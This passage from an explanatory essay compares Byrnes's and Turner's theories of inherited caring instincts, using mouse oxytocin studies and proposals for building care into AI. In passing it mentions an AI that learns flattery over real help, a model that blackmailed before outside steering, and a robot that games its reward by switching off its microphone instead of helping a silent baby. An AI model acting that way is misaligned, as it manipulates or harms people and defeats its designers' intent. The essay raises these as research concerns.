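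Other people's feelings are a harder case because no simple detector can read them. Byrnes proposes that a predictor learns from a person's own body to associate the idea of a feeling, such as pain, with having it. When that person looks at someone else, say a colleague, a built-in detector for other people briefly turns attention away from the person's own body. Any idea of pain at that moment is probably about the colleague, so the built-in part can treat the predictor's output as information about the colleague's feelings.

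Whether this leads to kindness depends on another setting, which runs from friend to enemy. Byrnes gives no formula, but a simplified version might be:

motivation = importance of the encounter × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose the importance is 0.5 and Zoe's apparent pleasure is −0.8, because she is in pain. If she is a friend, with a friendship value of 1, the result is −0.4, so her pain feels bad to the observer, who then has a reason to help. If she is an enemy, with a value of −1, the result is +0.4 and the observer enjoys her pain. Copying this circuit faithfully would copy spite along with compassion, so a developer would probably want to prevent the friendship value from becoming negative.

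Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. It is most active when another person makes eye contact or calls for attention, and that person is usually thinking about the observer then. An AI with this drive might learn that flattery pleases people as reliably as help does and takes less effort.

The design is also difficult to move to a machine because the predictor learns about pain from a body that can be in pain. A machine would need internal states that play a similar part. A homeostatic robot has some, such as a low battery, but it isn't obvious that learning about its battery level would help it recognise grief.

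### Testing the two accounts on the mouse

Turner's account fits the mouse well. The mouse responds to a sound it can hear, and nothing in the experiments requires genes to target a concept such as "my child". *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* notes that mothers also retrieve pups that aren't their own. But the mouse is an easy case for Turner because a call is the kind of direct sensory cue he already thinks genes can use, so it can't show whether genes can also target anything more abstract.

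Byrnes examined Marlin and colleagues' experiment in *On oxytocin sensitive neurons in auditory cortex*. The cells in auditory cortex that respond to oxytocin connect only to their neighbours, so they can't send signals to the built-in part of the brain. Byrnes had first hoped that oxytocin marked the cells that recognise pup calls so that they could send such signals, which would have been a neat example of his theory.

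He now thinks oxytocin in this area makes a mother more likely to pay attention to any sound. A mother with a nest of babies can't easily leave, so she needs to hear more than a mouse living alone, which can run from danger and would waste time investigating every rustling leaf. On this view, the circuits that make her fetch a pup are elsewhere in the brain.

The evidence is mixed. Byrnes cites a study in which cells in nursing mothers were more sensitive to pure tones, as his idea predicts. Marlin and colleagues found that mouse mothers and inexperienced females responded similarly to pure tones and differed only in their response to pup calls. But the mice were under anaesthetic during the recordings, so the recordings are a poor test of attention.

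Byrnes also criticises the statistics. The researchers compared how many mice had retrieved a pup within 12 hours, and he suspects they chose this cut-off after seeing the results. He still thinks the effect is probably real, and a later experiment supports this view. In *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling* (2023), researchers infused an inactive form of oxytocin into the left auditory cortex and activated it with light. More of these females began to retrieve pups within 12 hours than did females whose light stayed off.

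The evidence from mice therefore supports Turner and Byrnes's shared idea that simple inherited signals can train a caring response. It supports Byrnes's compassion circuit much less, because a mouse could fetch a calling pup without any sense of what the pup feels.

### From mice to machines

In mice, researchers have changed the teaching signal and measured the effect on care. The proposals for AI are at a much earlier stage. Hinton described a goal and LeCun a general architecture. Byrnes's preprint, last revised in May 2026, is a hypothesis about the brain, not a working system. He considers its first steps "rock-solid" but its specific social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best.

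Some parts of a caring instinct exist separately. Singh and colleagues found built-in rewards that helped agents learn, but those agents were looking after themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues stopped their model's blackmail by adjusting it from outside to add "calm". Neither result shows a machine that has learned to care about someone.

A simulated nursery would be a reasonable place to start. A robot could begin with a built-in response to crying and learn what usually goes with it, such as an empty bottle or a high temperature. Researchers could then present it with a feverish baby too weak to cry, a radio playing a recorded cry, and a switch that turns off its microphone. A robot that cared for the baby should go to the silent child, learn to ignore the radio and leave the switch alone. A robot that had learned only to end the noise would have a strong incentive to use the switch and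 no reason to go to the silent child.
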